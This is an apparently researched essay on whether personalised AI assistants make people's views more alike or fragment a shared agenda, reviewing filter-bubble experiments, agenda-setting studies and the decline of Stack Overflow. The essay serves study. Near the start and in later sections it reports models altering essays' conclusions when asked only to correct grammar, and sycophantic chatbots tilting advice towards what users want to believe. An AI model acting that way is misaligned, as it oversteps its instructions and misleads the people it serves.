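A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids self-selection. They had three companies' models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and tended to make the essays more favourable to self-driving cars. The models changed some essays' conclusions even when told to correct only the grammar.

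There are signs that assistants make people's views more alike outside the laboratory too. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-written reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a large AI conference, where a detection tool had classed 21% of all reviews as AI-generated. The AI-written reviews gave less weight to clarity and importance and more to reproducibility and scalability, and their scores averaged one point higher. The reviewers who submitted them had adopted a common set of standards, perhaps without meaning to.

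Using several companies' models may not restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as writing a motto or describing a product. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same motto word for word.

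Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. They found that even when two answers to the same request gave different ideas, 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the similarity level that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under this stricter test. However, nobody had collected human answers to the same requests for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so users can reduce the sameness themselves.

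Evidence on opinions also points towards convergence. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested the main chatbots using tens of thousands of survey responses and found that they all nudge people away from the most extreme positions. Hvylya, a news site reporting on the analysis, says Grok pulls people towards the centre-right, but GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pull them towards the centre-left.

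The best evidence on how people then act is an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which a chatbot made the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions more alike. This convergence was clear in 10 of the 30 kinds of decision, while the opposite effect was clear in only one. The convergence was larger among people who already used AI at least weekly. As for facts, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that chatbots strengthened British users' belief in true information, and weakened their belief in false information, as much as web searches did.

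### How both can be true

The two sets of studies reach different results partly because they measure different things. Sourati and colleagues' study of 880,000 texts, as summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), found that language models made style more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Two briefings on the flood barrier could have the same tone and structure and report the same water level, but still put different problems first.

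Tailored answers can also bring people's opinions closer together. Suppose views on the barrier run from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour), and an assistant's default answer sits at *d*. For a user with view *u*, tailoring moves the answer a fraction *s* of the way from *d* to *u*. The user then moves a fraction *m* of the way towards the answer. The gap between two users' answers is *s* times the original gap between their views, and the gap between their views afterwards is

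new gap = old gap × (1 − *m*(1 − *s*)).

Take two residents at 2 and 8, a default of 4, and *m* = 0.2.

| What the residents read | Answers | Views afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 2 and 8 | 6 |
| One answer for both (*s* = 0) | 4 and 4 | 2.4 and 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Half-tailored answers (*s* = 0.5) | 3 and 6 | 2.2 and 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Fully tailored answers (*s* = 1) | 2 and 8 | 2 and 8 | 6 |

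The half-tailored assistants give clearly different answers but still narrow the gap, because each answer is closer to the middle than the user's own view. This could explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot narrowed the gap despite its sycophancy, and why extra sycophancy weakened the effect. If an assistant gave answers more extreme than the user's own view, *s* would be above 1 and the gap would grow.

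Whether assistants make people more alike or more different therefore depends partly on what they replace. An assistant brings a resident closer to the neighbours if the resident would otherwise have read nothing about the barrier, but someone who gives up the local newspaper for a tuned briefing ends up further from the neighbours than if they had kept reading the paper. Experiments that compare a chatbot with no chatbot can detect only the first effect.

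The calculation may make tailored advice look better than it is, since it assumes that people respond to every answer in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how its user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this can discount the tilt, but they still learn less. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake agreement for evidence, and their politics begin to distort their factual beliefs.

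Not every kind of sameness helps a group act. If residents ask an assistant to draft their letters to the council, and the drafts come out as neutral as the essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, the council will receive similar, balanced letters and learn little about who objects to the barrier. Gârbacea sees personalisation as a remedy for this kind of uniformity. Ideally, assistants would give people the same basic facts while preserving differences in what they say they want.

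### Measuring the overlap

None of these studies compares the answers real users get under their own settings. Researchers could run a better test by asking several hundred people to put the same question, such as "What should my town do about flooding?", to their usual assistant in the same week. They would then list the facts, sources, problems and recommendations in each answer and measure how much the answers overlap in each category.

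The overlap between people's answers means little without a baseline, as the dispute over Jiang and colleagues' results shows. Each participant should therefore ask the question twice, in separate chats. Suppose one person's two answers share 50% of their facts and 50% of their recommendations, while different people's answers share 45% of their facts and 20% of their recommendations. Random variation would explain most of the difference in facts, but the assistants would be giving people different advice. Asking the same question from new accounts with no history would show how much of the difference comes from which company's assistant people use.

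Average overlap between pairs of answers can also be misleading, because pairs could overlap a good deal even if no single fact reached everyone. The council needs to know how many residents have heard that the vote is on Thursday, so the study should report the share of all answers that contain each important fact.

Parts of this method already exist. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) scores the political lean of search results based partly on how often liberals and conservatives share each website on Facebook. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) puts users' questions from 1,019 real political conversations with ChatGPT to five other models, which separates differences between models from differences between users. A researcher on an MIT study of chatbots' election answers told Fortune (2025) that such monitoring should accompany every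 American election.

The results would also need weighting by how people use assistants. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, and Mochizuki and Noguchi cite a survey in which about 30% of prompts to language models involved looking for information. Neither figure counts the people who follow the news through an assistant or those who have changed its default settings. Answers can be tailored even to people who keep the defaults, since Karadal and Keküllüoğlu note that ChatGPT's memory is on unless the user turns it off. The study should therefore record each participant's settings. It should also collect the briefings that assistants send without a specific question, because the tenant who wanted no local politics, for example, would never have asked about flooding.

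## What did research on filter bubbles find, and does it apply to assistants?

The fear that personalised information divides people is older than AI assistants, and most of the evidence on it comes from social media feeds. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, named the problem in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) and argued that websites that learn a user's tastes will keep showing more of the same, until each person lives in a separate world of information. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more broadly in *#Republic* (2017) that citizens of a democracy need to encounter material they would not have chosen and to have some experiences in common.

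Researchers have mostly tested Pariser's version. In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) explain that news recommenders favour articles that fit users' politics, this one-sided selection strengthens users' existing views, and society may become more polarised as a result. Applying the argument to a town that has to decide on a flood barrier requires three claims: the algorithm narrows what people see, narrow exposure changes their attitudes, and, as an added step, changed attitudes harm their joint decisions. Any of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

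Polarisation can be *ideological*, meaning distance between people's views on issues, or *affective*, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Do algorithms narrow what people see?

Facebook's feed algorithm increased the share of posts people saw from like-minded sources, but only slightly. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In one of them, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some users got a feed that showed the newest posts first. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists the effects on Facebook. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what people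 saw with the algorithm and 48.1% without it. Opposing sources supplied 20.7% with it and 18.7% without it, so the algorithm showed people a little more from both political sides and less from the middle. Most of the like-minded content came from friends, pages and groups that users had chosen, and it remained when the algorithm was removed.

Few people were in anything close to a complete filter bubble. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones, and about one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Exposure to political news was more divided. Iyer describes a companion study of 208 million users, in which liberals and conservatives differed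 more in the political news they saw than in the news that could have reached them, and most in what they clicked on or shared.

X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in Democrats' feeds, which Pariser did not predict. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared what the same users would see in the algorithmic feed and in a chronological one. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 54.2% and 52.4%. An algorithm that only confirmed people's views would have shown Democrats a smaller share of conservative posts. However, X's algorithm favoured activists from each user's own side, and it showed posts from news organisations 58% less often.

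### Does a one-sided feed change attitudes?

Nyhan and colleagues tested the second link on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months around the election, they moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half, which cut those posts' share of what users saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. They compared the two groups on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None differed measurably, and the results rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

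The other Meta experiments had similar results. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of polarisation after three months without the algorithm. According to Iyer, removing reshared posts made no detectable difference to polarisation either. Another team paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, in an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

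These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much Facebook's algorithm changed attitudes. If removing 17.5 percentage points of like-minded content changes attitudes by at most 0.12 standard deviations, and the effect is proportional, then the 5.6 points that the algorithm added would change them by less than 0.04. But proportionality is a strong assumption. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought it unethical to increase it, and they warn that increasing it could polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them.

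Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched if they were using the balanced version of the site, and three did if they were using the slanted version. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

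The slanted version changed which videos people chose but had little effect on their opinions. Among conservatives, it lowered the liberal share of chosen videos by 12 percentage points. Only two effects on opinion were statistically clear, both in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), opinions shifted by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations grow steadily more extreme. Participants watched fixed sequences of videos, and whether the sequence became more extreme made no detectable difference.

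Three recommendations out of four instead of two is a mild change, but an assistant tuned to a user's politics could leave out the other side. Ludwig and colleagues tested something closer to that. They trained a recommender on real articles about migration, using ratings from readers whose politics they knew, and tested it on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. Participants read five articles, choosing each from a set of six. One group chose from articles that people with similar politics had liked, a second from an even mix, and a third from a random selection.

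In both countries, matched recommendations made the views of political moderates more extreme than random recommendations did. The regression results imply an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation for someone at the exact centre. Ludwig and colleagues found no such effect among people with stronger political views, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Matched recommendations did not increase affective polarisation in either country. The even mix reduced it among German moderates but increased it among Germans with extreme views.

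Part of the explanation may be that like-minded content can polarise people whether or not an algorithm picked it. Kelm's *How algorithmically curated online environments influence users' political polarization* reports two experiments in which like-minded arguments polarised participants more than opposing arguments did. Algorithmic selection did not amplify this effect, except slightly on one topic.

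### Two experiments on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed the tone of people's feeds. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts down for some participants and inserted extra ones for others.

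People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each difference with three years or more of change in Americans' attitudes. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

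In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's unaltered algorithm by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among the quarter or so who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

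Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the people who had been using it, probably because it had already changed whom they followed and switching it off did not undo those choices. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and by the end of the experiment their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey missed.

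### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers changed | Length of exposure | Dislike of the other party | Views on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off (Facebook, Instagram) | Three months | No clear change | No clear change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content (Facebook) | Three months | No clear change | No clear change |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided recommendations (copy of YouTube) | About 23 minutes | No clear change | Little or no change |
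| Ludwig and colleagues | Articles matched to the reader's politics | Five articles | No clear change | Moderates slightly more extreme |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts (X) | One week | Changed by 2 to 2.5 degrees | Not measured |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on (X) | Seven weeks | No clear change | More conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off (X) | Seven weeks | No clear change | No clear change |

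Political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, but roughly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. A change to the whole feed therefore affects many more political posts on X than on Facebook.

The experiments also selected posts differently. Nyhan and colleagues selected them by the politics of their source, which removed only 1.24 uncivil posts a day from the average participant's feed. Piccardi and colleagues selected them by content. Their participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 10.6% of them of the flagged kind, so cutting those by 91% removed about 15 a day. The two teams defined incivility differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that contempt in a post affects people's feelings more than the post's source does.

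The experiments also differ in whether researchers turned the algorithm on or off. Most Facebook users in 2020 had spent years with the algorithm, so the Meta experiments resemble the half of the X experiment that turned it off, which found no effect. Duration explains less of the difference in results, because five articles had an effect in Germany and the United States while three months of altered Facebook feeds did not. However, no experiment has lasted for years.

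Meta also changed its feed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In roughly the same period, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed unusually little untrustworthy news. This mainly undermines their finding that the algorithm reduces exposure to untrustworthy sources, but it also makes their null result on polarisation weaker evidence about ordinary times.

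### What the experiments did not measure

Almost all the outcomes in these studies concern what one person thinks, feels or knows. None of the researchers tested the third link by giving participants a joint decision to make, or checked whether people knew what others had seen. The closest measure of beliefs about others comes from the Meta experiment on reshared posts, in which researchers asked people how polarised they thought politics was and detected no change.

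Voting is the closest outcome to joint action. Leaving Facebook or Instagram had no significant effect on turnout, and Iyer reports that the experiment rules out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points. But a presidential election needs little coordination, because everyone knows the date and the candidates, and people can vote without knowing whether their neighbours will. Coordination is harder for the flood town's thousand households, because each one's willingness to pay may depend on what it expects the others to do.

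Whether or not studies find polarisation, they therefore don't settle whether personalised information weakens collective action. Residents could be friendly and moderate and still miss the vote because half of them had never heard of it. Two factions that detest each other could still build the barrier if both know that the river is rising.

Some findings on knowledge even count against the thesis. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on knowledge of recent news, though they became slightly better at telling true claims from false ones. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, and its results support the earlier findings on news knowledge. A personalised feed can evidently bring news to people who would otherwise miss it.

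The experiments also share a design that could hide a loss of common ground. Researchers changed the feeds of individuals scattered across a country, while nearly everyone around them kept their usual feeds. Suppose all thousand residents of the town read the same newspaper, so any two can assume they have both seen the front page. If one resident switches to a personal briefing, that assumption fails for 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%. If half of the residents switch, it fails for 75% of pairs. A study that follows one switcher would find almost nothing, even if widespread switching would have a large effect on the town. To measure that effect, researchers would have to assign whole towns, workplaces or groups of friends to different systems.

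### Writing answers instead of selecting posts

A feed can show only what somebody has already posted, which limits how closely it can suit one person. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that recommenders may polarise people less in countries whose media offer less polarising material. An assistant isn't limited to existing material. If no journalist has written about the flood barrier from the point of view of a shopkeeper who distrusts public spending but loves the marsh, the shopkeeper's assistant can write that article in seconds. Slanted answers could therefore have stronger effects than the weak ones found for slanted feeds.

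An assistant can also remove clues about slant when it puts sources into its own words. When Liu and colleagues showed people only a recommendation page, with thumbnails and channel names, the participants could guess a video's political leaning better than chance. An assistant may instead present a campaign group's figures and a government report in the same even tone. The experiment by Ludwig and colleagues is the closest to this, because they removed outlet names, author names and all images, and it did find an effect on views.

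On the other hand, an assistant's answers reflect its own defaults. Some systems keep these defaults whatever the user's politics, and the defaults may pull people towards the centre. A feed of other people's posts has no comparable common author.

Feeds and assistants also differ in how closely people read political content and how often they encounter it. On Facebook, a political post competes with holiday photographs, and most users scroll past it. Somebody who asks an assistant whether to support the levy gets several paragraphs on that question and probably reads them. One answer may matter more than one post, but people may ask assistants about politics far less often than they see it in a feed.

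### Private conversations instead of visible posts

The findings on hostility from X may not apply well to assistants. Piccardi and colleagues found that angry posts made people colder towards the other party, but a private chat with an assistant contains no insults from strangers unless the user looks for them. Someone who moves from X to an assistant for political news may well come to dislike opponents less, though none of these studies tested that directly.

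Privacy, however, makes common knowledge harder to form. Even a highly personalised feed shows how many people liked or commented on a post. In the data that Gauthier and colleagues collected, the average post in X's algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes and 722 comments. Those numbers are a crude public signal that thousands of others have read the post, and the comments show how some of them reacted. A resident who sees 400 likes on the council's flood warning learns that many neighbours have seen it too, which they wouldn't learn from a private briefing containing the same warning.

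A society that moved from feeds to assistants could become less hostile and worse at coordinating at the same time. Researchers who used only a feeling thermometer would record this change as an improvement.

### Chosen settings instead of inferred tastes

Feeds mostly infer what people want from what they click on, and clicks are a poor guide to what they would want on reflection. A person may stop to read an insult without wanting more insults. An individually steerable assistant can follow written instructions instead, so its user could ask for calm, balanced briefings that an engagement-driven feed would be unlikely to provide. Current assistants follow instructions, but their memory features also infer preferences from past chats.

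Deliberate choices can also narrow what people see. Ludwig and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Dylko and colleagues, who gave people tools for customising their information. Moderates then saw much less material that challenged their views. People with extreme views saw only a little less, because they had seen little of it to begin with. If assistants work the same way, the residents who lose the most exposure to opposing views will be the moderates, who might otherwise have brokered a compromise on the barrier.

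The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues also suggests that such choices last. Following an account takes one click, and its posts keep appearing long after the reason for following it has faded. A standing instruction to an assistant could persist in the same way. A resident who asks for sceptical coverage of the council during an argument over parking may still be getting it two years later, when the council proposes the barrier.

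### Asking for the other side

Users can ask an assistant for the best case against their own view and get it at once, which is difficult with a feed. This is probably the strongest reason to expect assistants to do less harm than feeds, though how much it helps depends on whether people ask.

The evidence from recommendations is mildly discouraging. *Selective exposure* is the tendency to choose information that agrees with what one already thinks. Participants in the YouTube experiments chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than random choice would produce, a weak preference. The preference looks stronger in Ludwig and colleagues' results. Left-wing Germans given an even mix of recommendations still read, on average, 2.82 articles out of five that suited their politics, nearly the same number as those given matched recommendations (2.84) and over twice as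 many as those given a random selection (1.22). Right-wing Americans were an exception, reading 4.84 such articles with matched recommendations and only 2.04 with the even mix.

Early work on chatbots found that conversation could make this habit worse. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared conventional web search with search through a chatbot. People asked more one-sided questions when they used the chatbot, and a chatbot that shared their opinion increased the bias further. Companies have long since replaced those models, so the study now describes mainly historical products, though people's habits may have changed less.

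Later experiments on what people believed or chose after using a chatbot are more encouraging. The British study of political knowledge and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed that chatbots can inform people and move them away from their first leanings. Together with the 2024 result, these findings suggest that people may still get both sides of an issue when they ask one-sided questions.

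In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, an ordinary model gave opposing arguments without being asked. It gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments, so about 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning. On Facebook, the median user got 14.7% of their content from opposing sources, and in the slanted YouTube feed, one in four recommendations favored the other side. Arguments, posts and videos are not equivalent units, but the untuned assistant provided a larger share of opposing content than either feed.

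Tuning could remove that advantage. A user who writes "argue from my values" into an assistant's instructions may unintentionally stop it from presenting opposing arguments and so lose most of the correction, as happened with the more sycophantic version in the same experiment.

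## Can people set a shared agenda if assistants choose what each of them hears about?

Before the flood town can decide on a barrier, enough residents have to see flooding as a problem the town should deal with. Newspapers and broadcasters used to bring this about partly by giving some issues more space than others.

In a 1972 study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested whether voters' concerns matched the news media's emphasis. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They compared the answers with how much emphasis the news media had given each issue. Media Studies, an educational website, gives a correlation above 0.96 for both major and minor news reports, where 1 would be a perfect match. Voters paid more attention to issues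 their preferred party raised, but their concerns still closely followed the media's overall emphasis. The usual summary is that the news influences which issues people think about, though it may not determine their opinions on those issues.

The correlation is less conclusive than its size suggests. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* points out that the correlation compares the media's priorities with the pooled answers of one community, and that researchers later disagreed about which influenced the other. Editors may also cover what their readers already care about.

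### Why a public can attend to only a few issues

People can keep only a few issues in mind at once. Camargo, John and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda*, cite the psychological rule of thumb that people can handle about seven items, give or take two, which suggests that five to nine issues will get most of the public's attention at any time. They measure how divided that attention is with the *effective number of issues*:

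ENI = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of attention that issue *i* gets. If every resident names flooding as the town's main problem, the effective number is 1. If half name flooding, a quarter name rents, an eighth name schools, and an eighth name parking, it is 3.4. If ten issues each get a tenth of the attention, it is 10.

Even if each household can follow only a few issues, the public will share a short list only if households get their issues from the same places. Suppose there are seventy issues worth following and a thousand households that can each follow seven. If everyone reads a newspaper that picks seven, any two households will have all seven in common. If each household's assistant picks seven at random, two households will have 0.7 issues in common on average, and only about 100 of the thousand will follow any given issue, such as the barrier. Real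 assistants don't choose at random, and neighbours have interests in common, so the overlap would be higher.

### Did more media choice split the agenda?

Americans agree less than they used to about which problem matters most. *A Nation Fragmented* (Edy and Meirick, 2019), which covers 1975 to 2014, argues that consensus has declined since the heyday of broadcast news. *The effect of selective exposure on agenda diversity* (Wagner, 2023) reports that the most common answer in 1972 was defence, named by about 28% of Americans. In 2019, the most common answer was the way government operates, at 15.6%. But disagreement was already growing in the late 1980s, before personalised feeds existed. Researchers have linked the growth to rising education, partisanship and the number of news outlets.

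Wagner tested experimentally whether choosing a news story affects how many issues people consider important. In February 2021, 433 Americans either picked the story they most wanted to read from ten headlines, were shown an immigration story they hadn't chosen, or were shown no story. They then rated the importance of 15 issues. People who picked a story rated an average of 10.45 issues as important, compared with 9.66 for those shown the immigration story and 10.27 for those shown no story. Only the difference between picking a story and being shown one was statistically significant.

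Wagner concludes that choice fragments the agenda, but the experiment counted how many issues each person cared about without checking whether people cared about the same ones. If everybody had rated all 15 issues as important, Wagner's measure of disagreement would have been at its maximum even though everybody agreed. Meirick and Edy (2019) point out in *Consensus without focus* that news can also build consensus by adding to the issues each person cares about, because it can make people share concerns about problems outside their own experience. For example, a resident on high ground might start to worry about the river.

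Other research found that the shared agenda held together:

- *Still an Agenda Setter* followed 12 issues in Sweden from 1992 to 2014 and found very little evidence that traditional news media had lost influence over what the public considered important.
- Jokinsky, Lipsmeyer and colleagues, in *Look Over There. Where?*, found some polarisation in Americans' views of the most important problem, but different groups reacted to economic and international shocks in parallel.
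- Bruns (2018), in *Does Digital Media Diversity Weaken Public Consensus on the Important Societal Issues?*, reports on a conference talk by Sílvia Majó-Vázquez, who surveyed 725 people in Spain and tracked the web use of about half. People's online news diets went with longer and more varied lists of issues, but also with more issues in common.
- *Shrinking core?* looked at personalised news in particular, in a survey of 1,556 people. Users of personalised news were more interested in little-discussed topics, but this was because they were younger and more educated than other people.

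These findings don't necessarily conflict with the American decline, because groups can all respond to a big story and still agree less, in ordinary years, about what matters most. Majó-Vázquez also suggested that choice did less damage than people feared because most online news reading still goes to major established outlets. If an assistant took its news from those outlets but picked different stories for each reader, the outlets' popularity would no longer guarantee a common agenda.

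Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's test of ChatGPT gives a rough idea of how much difference tuning makes now. The Republican and Democratic versions each listed the world's three biggest problems, and the lists had only inequality in common. If half the public saw each list, the effective number of issues would rise from 3 to 4.8. A public can probably cope with that many. Assistants that produced a different list for each person could push the number far higher, but the test covered only two political profiles, so we can't tell from it whether they would.

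### Grievances that nobody can compare

People can also miss a common problem because each of them sees only their own part of it. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) make this argument about online advertising in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. It goes as follows:

1. Many ads do harm only in certain contexts. A gambling ad may be harmless to most readers but exploit people in a deprived area. Never seeing an ad, such as one for a local job, can be harmful too.
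2. Regulators have relied heavily on complaints, which mostly come from people who are not at risk themselves. A financial adviser might report an ad for a fraudulent tax service, or a teacher might report a fashion ad that plays on teenagers' insecurities.
3. These people can complain because they see the ad and have some idea who else sees it. Readers of a printed newspaper know that every other reader gets the same ads.
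4. Targeting hides this. The teacher may never see the ads that teenagers get.
5. So the harm continues, but the people most likely to object don't know about it.

Milano and colleagues call this loss of shared context "epistemic fragmentation". It differs from a filter bubble because someone could see a wide variety of ads and still not know what anyone else was seeing. Showing people more varied material would help with a filter bubble but not with fragmentation.

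Milano and colleagues also explain why two common remedies fall short. People given more control over their own ads still don't learn what ads others see. Regulators can monitor ads directly, but they need to know which groups to watch, and ideas about what counts as harmful change over time. Milano and colleagues want ordinary people to be able to see some of what others are shown.

Their objection to individual control applies to steerable assistants. Suppose forty households in the flood town get water in their cellars after heavy rain, and each gets sound advice from its assistant about pumps and sealant. The cause is a blocked drain that the council could clear in a day, but no household learns that the others have the same problem, however well it has tuned its assistant. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* adds that fragmentation can stop people from making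 sense of their own experiences. The households, for example, may go on believing that the water gets in because their walls are bad.

Milano and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not estimate how many complaints targeting has prevented. Next-door neighbours with wet cellars would probably talk to each other anyway. The danger is greater when the people affected are scattered, for instance if a few hundred tenants across a country all get the same bad advice about their deposits. Outsiders would also find assistants harder to check than ads. Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, notes that people tell assistants intimate things, so auditing the conversations would raise serious privacy problems.

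### Questions that people used to ask in public

When someone asks about a wet cellar on a public forum, they get an answer and everyone else can see that the problem exists. Programmers had a huge public forum in Stack Overflow, but they have almost stopped posting questions there.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied the first six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, the researchers compared the site with four others where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were programming forums for Russian and Chinese users, who could not officially get ChatGPT, and two were mathematics forums, because early ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. Relative to these sites,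 activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% after six months. Beginners and experts both posted less, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so ChatGPT was not just replacing poor questions. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reached a similar estimate for questions alone, a 28% fall by May 2023.

That was only the beginning of the collapse, as the figures in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) show.

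| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

The decline also has causes other than AI. The number of questions had fallen by well over a third between 2016 and 2022, and many users disliked the site's strict moderation. *Questions Humans Still Ask* (Poleg, 2026) adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the rules on AI content make it impossible to attribute the whole decline since 2022 to AI. The figures also leave out people who read old answers without asking anything.

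Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who found that after ChatGPT's release, public questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while those that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or roughly 1,672 a month. By July 2026, the question-and-answer site they studied was getting fewer questions in total each month than that increase alone. Even if people had kept asking novel questions publicly, the public would also need to see the repetitive ones, because repetition is how people learn that a problem is widespread.

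How far this applies to civic life is uncertain. Programmers mostly want an answer, and an assistant gives them one faster. People who complain about the council in a neighbourhood group often want others to hear them, which a private chat can't provide. The cellar question is more like the programmers' questions, since each household just wants a dry cellar.

When people ask assistants questions in private, the information goes to the companies that own the models, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out. An AI company could therefore know that forty households in one town had asked about water in their cellars, even if neither the households nor the council knew that so many had. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, propose that AI systems send questions they can't resolve to public forums. In simulations with data from real forums, the AI system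 and the forum each got more than half the benefit they would have had from sharing all their information. But this would make only the hard questions public, and the cellar questions would stay private because assistants can answer them.

### Media made for one person

Residents who never compare problems directly might still learn about each other's problems through small talk, which is easier when they have read or watched the same things. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, in Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, argue that AI could take away this shared material. They imagine a fan of Ohio State's college football team whose AI system writes articles, makes podcasts and invents scandals about a rival team, all for that one fan. Generating text is so cheap that no two people need to get the same article, so the fan's picture of college football no longer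 matches anyone else's, even among Ohio State fans. Bergstrom and Ogbunu predict that a society of such people would be unable to make good decisions together.

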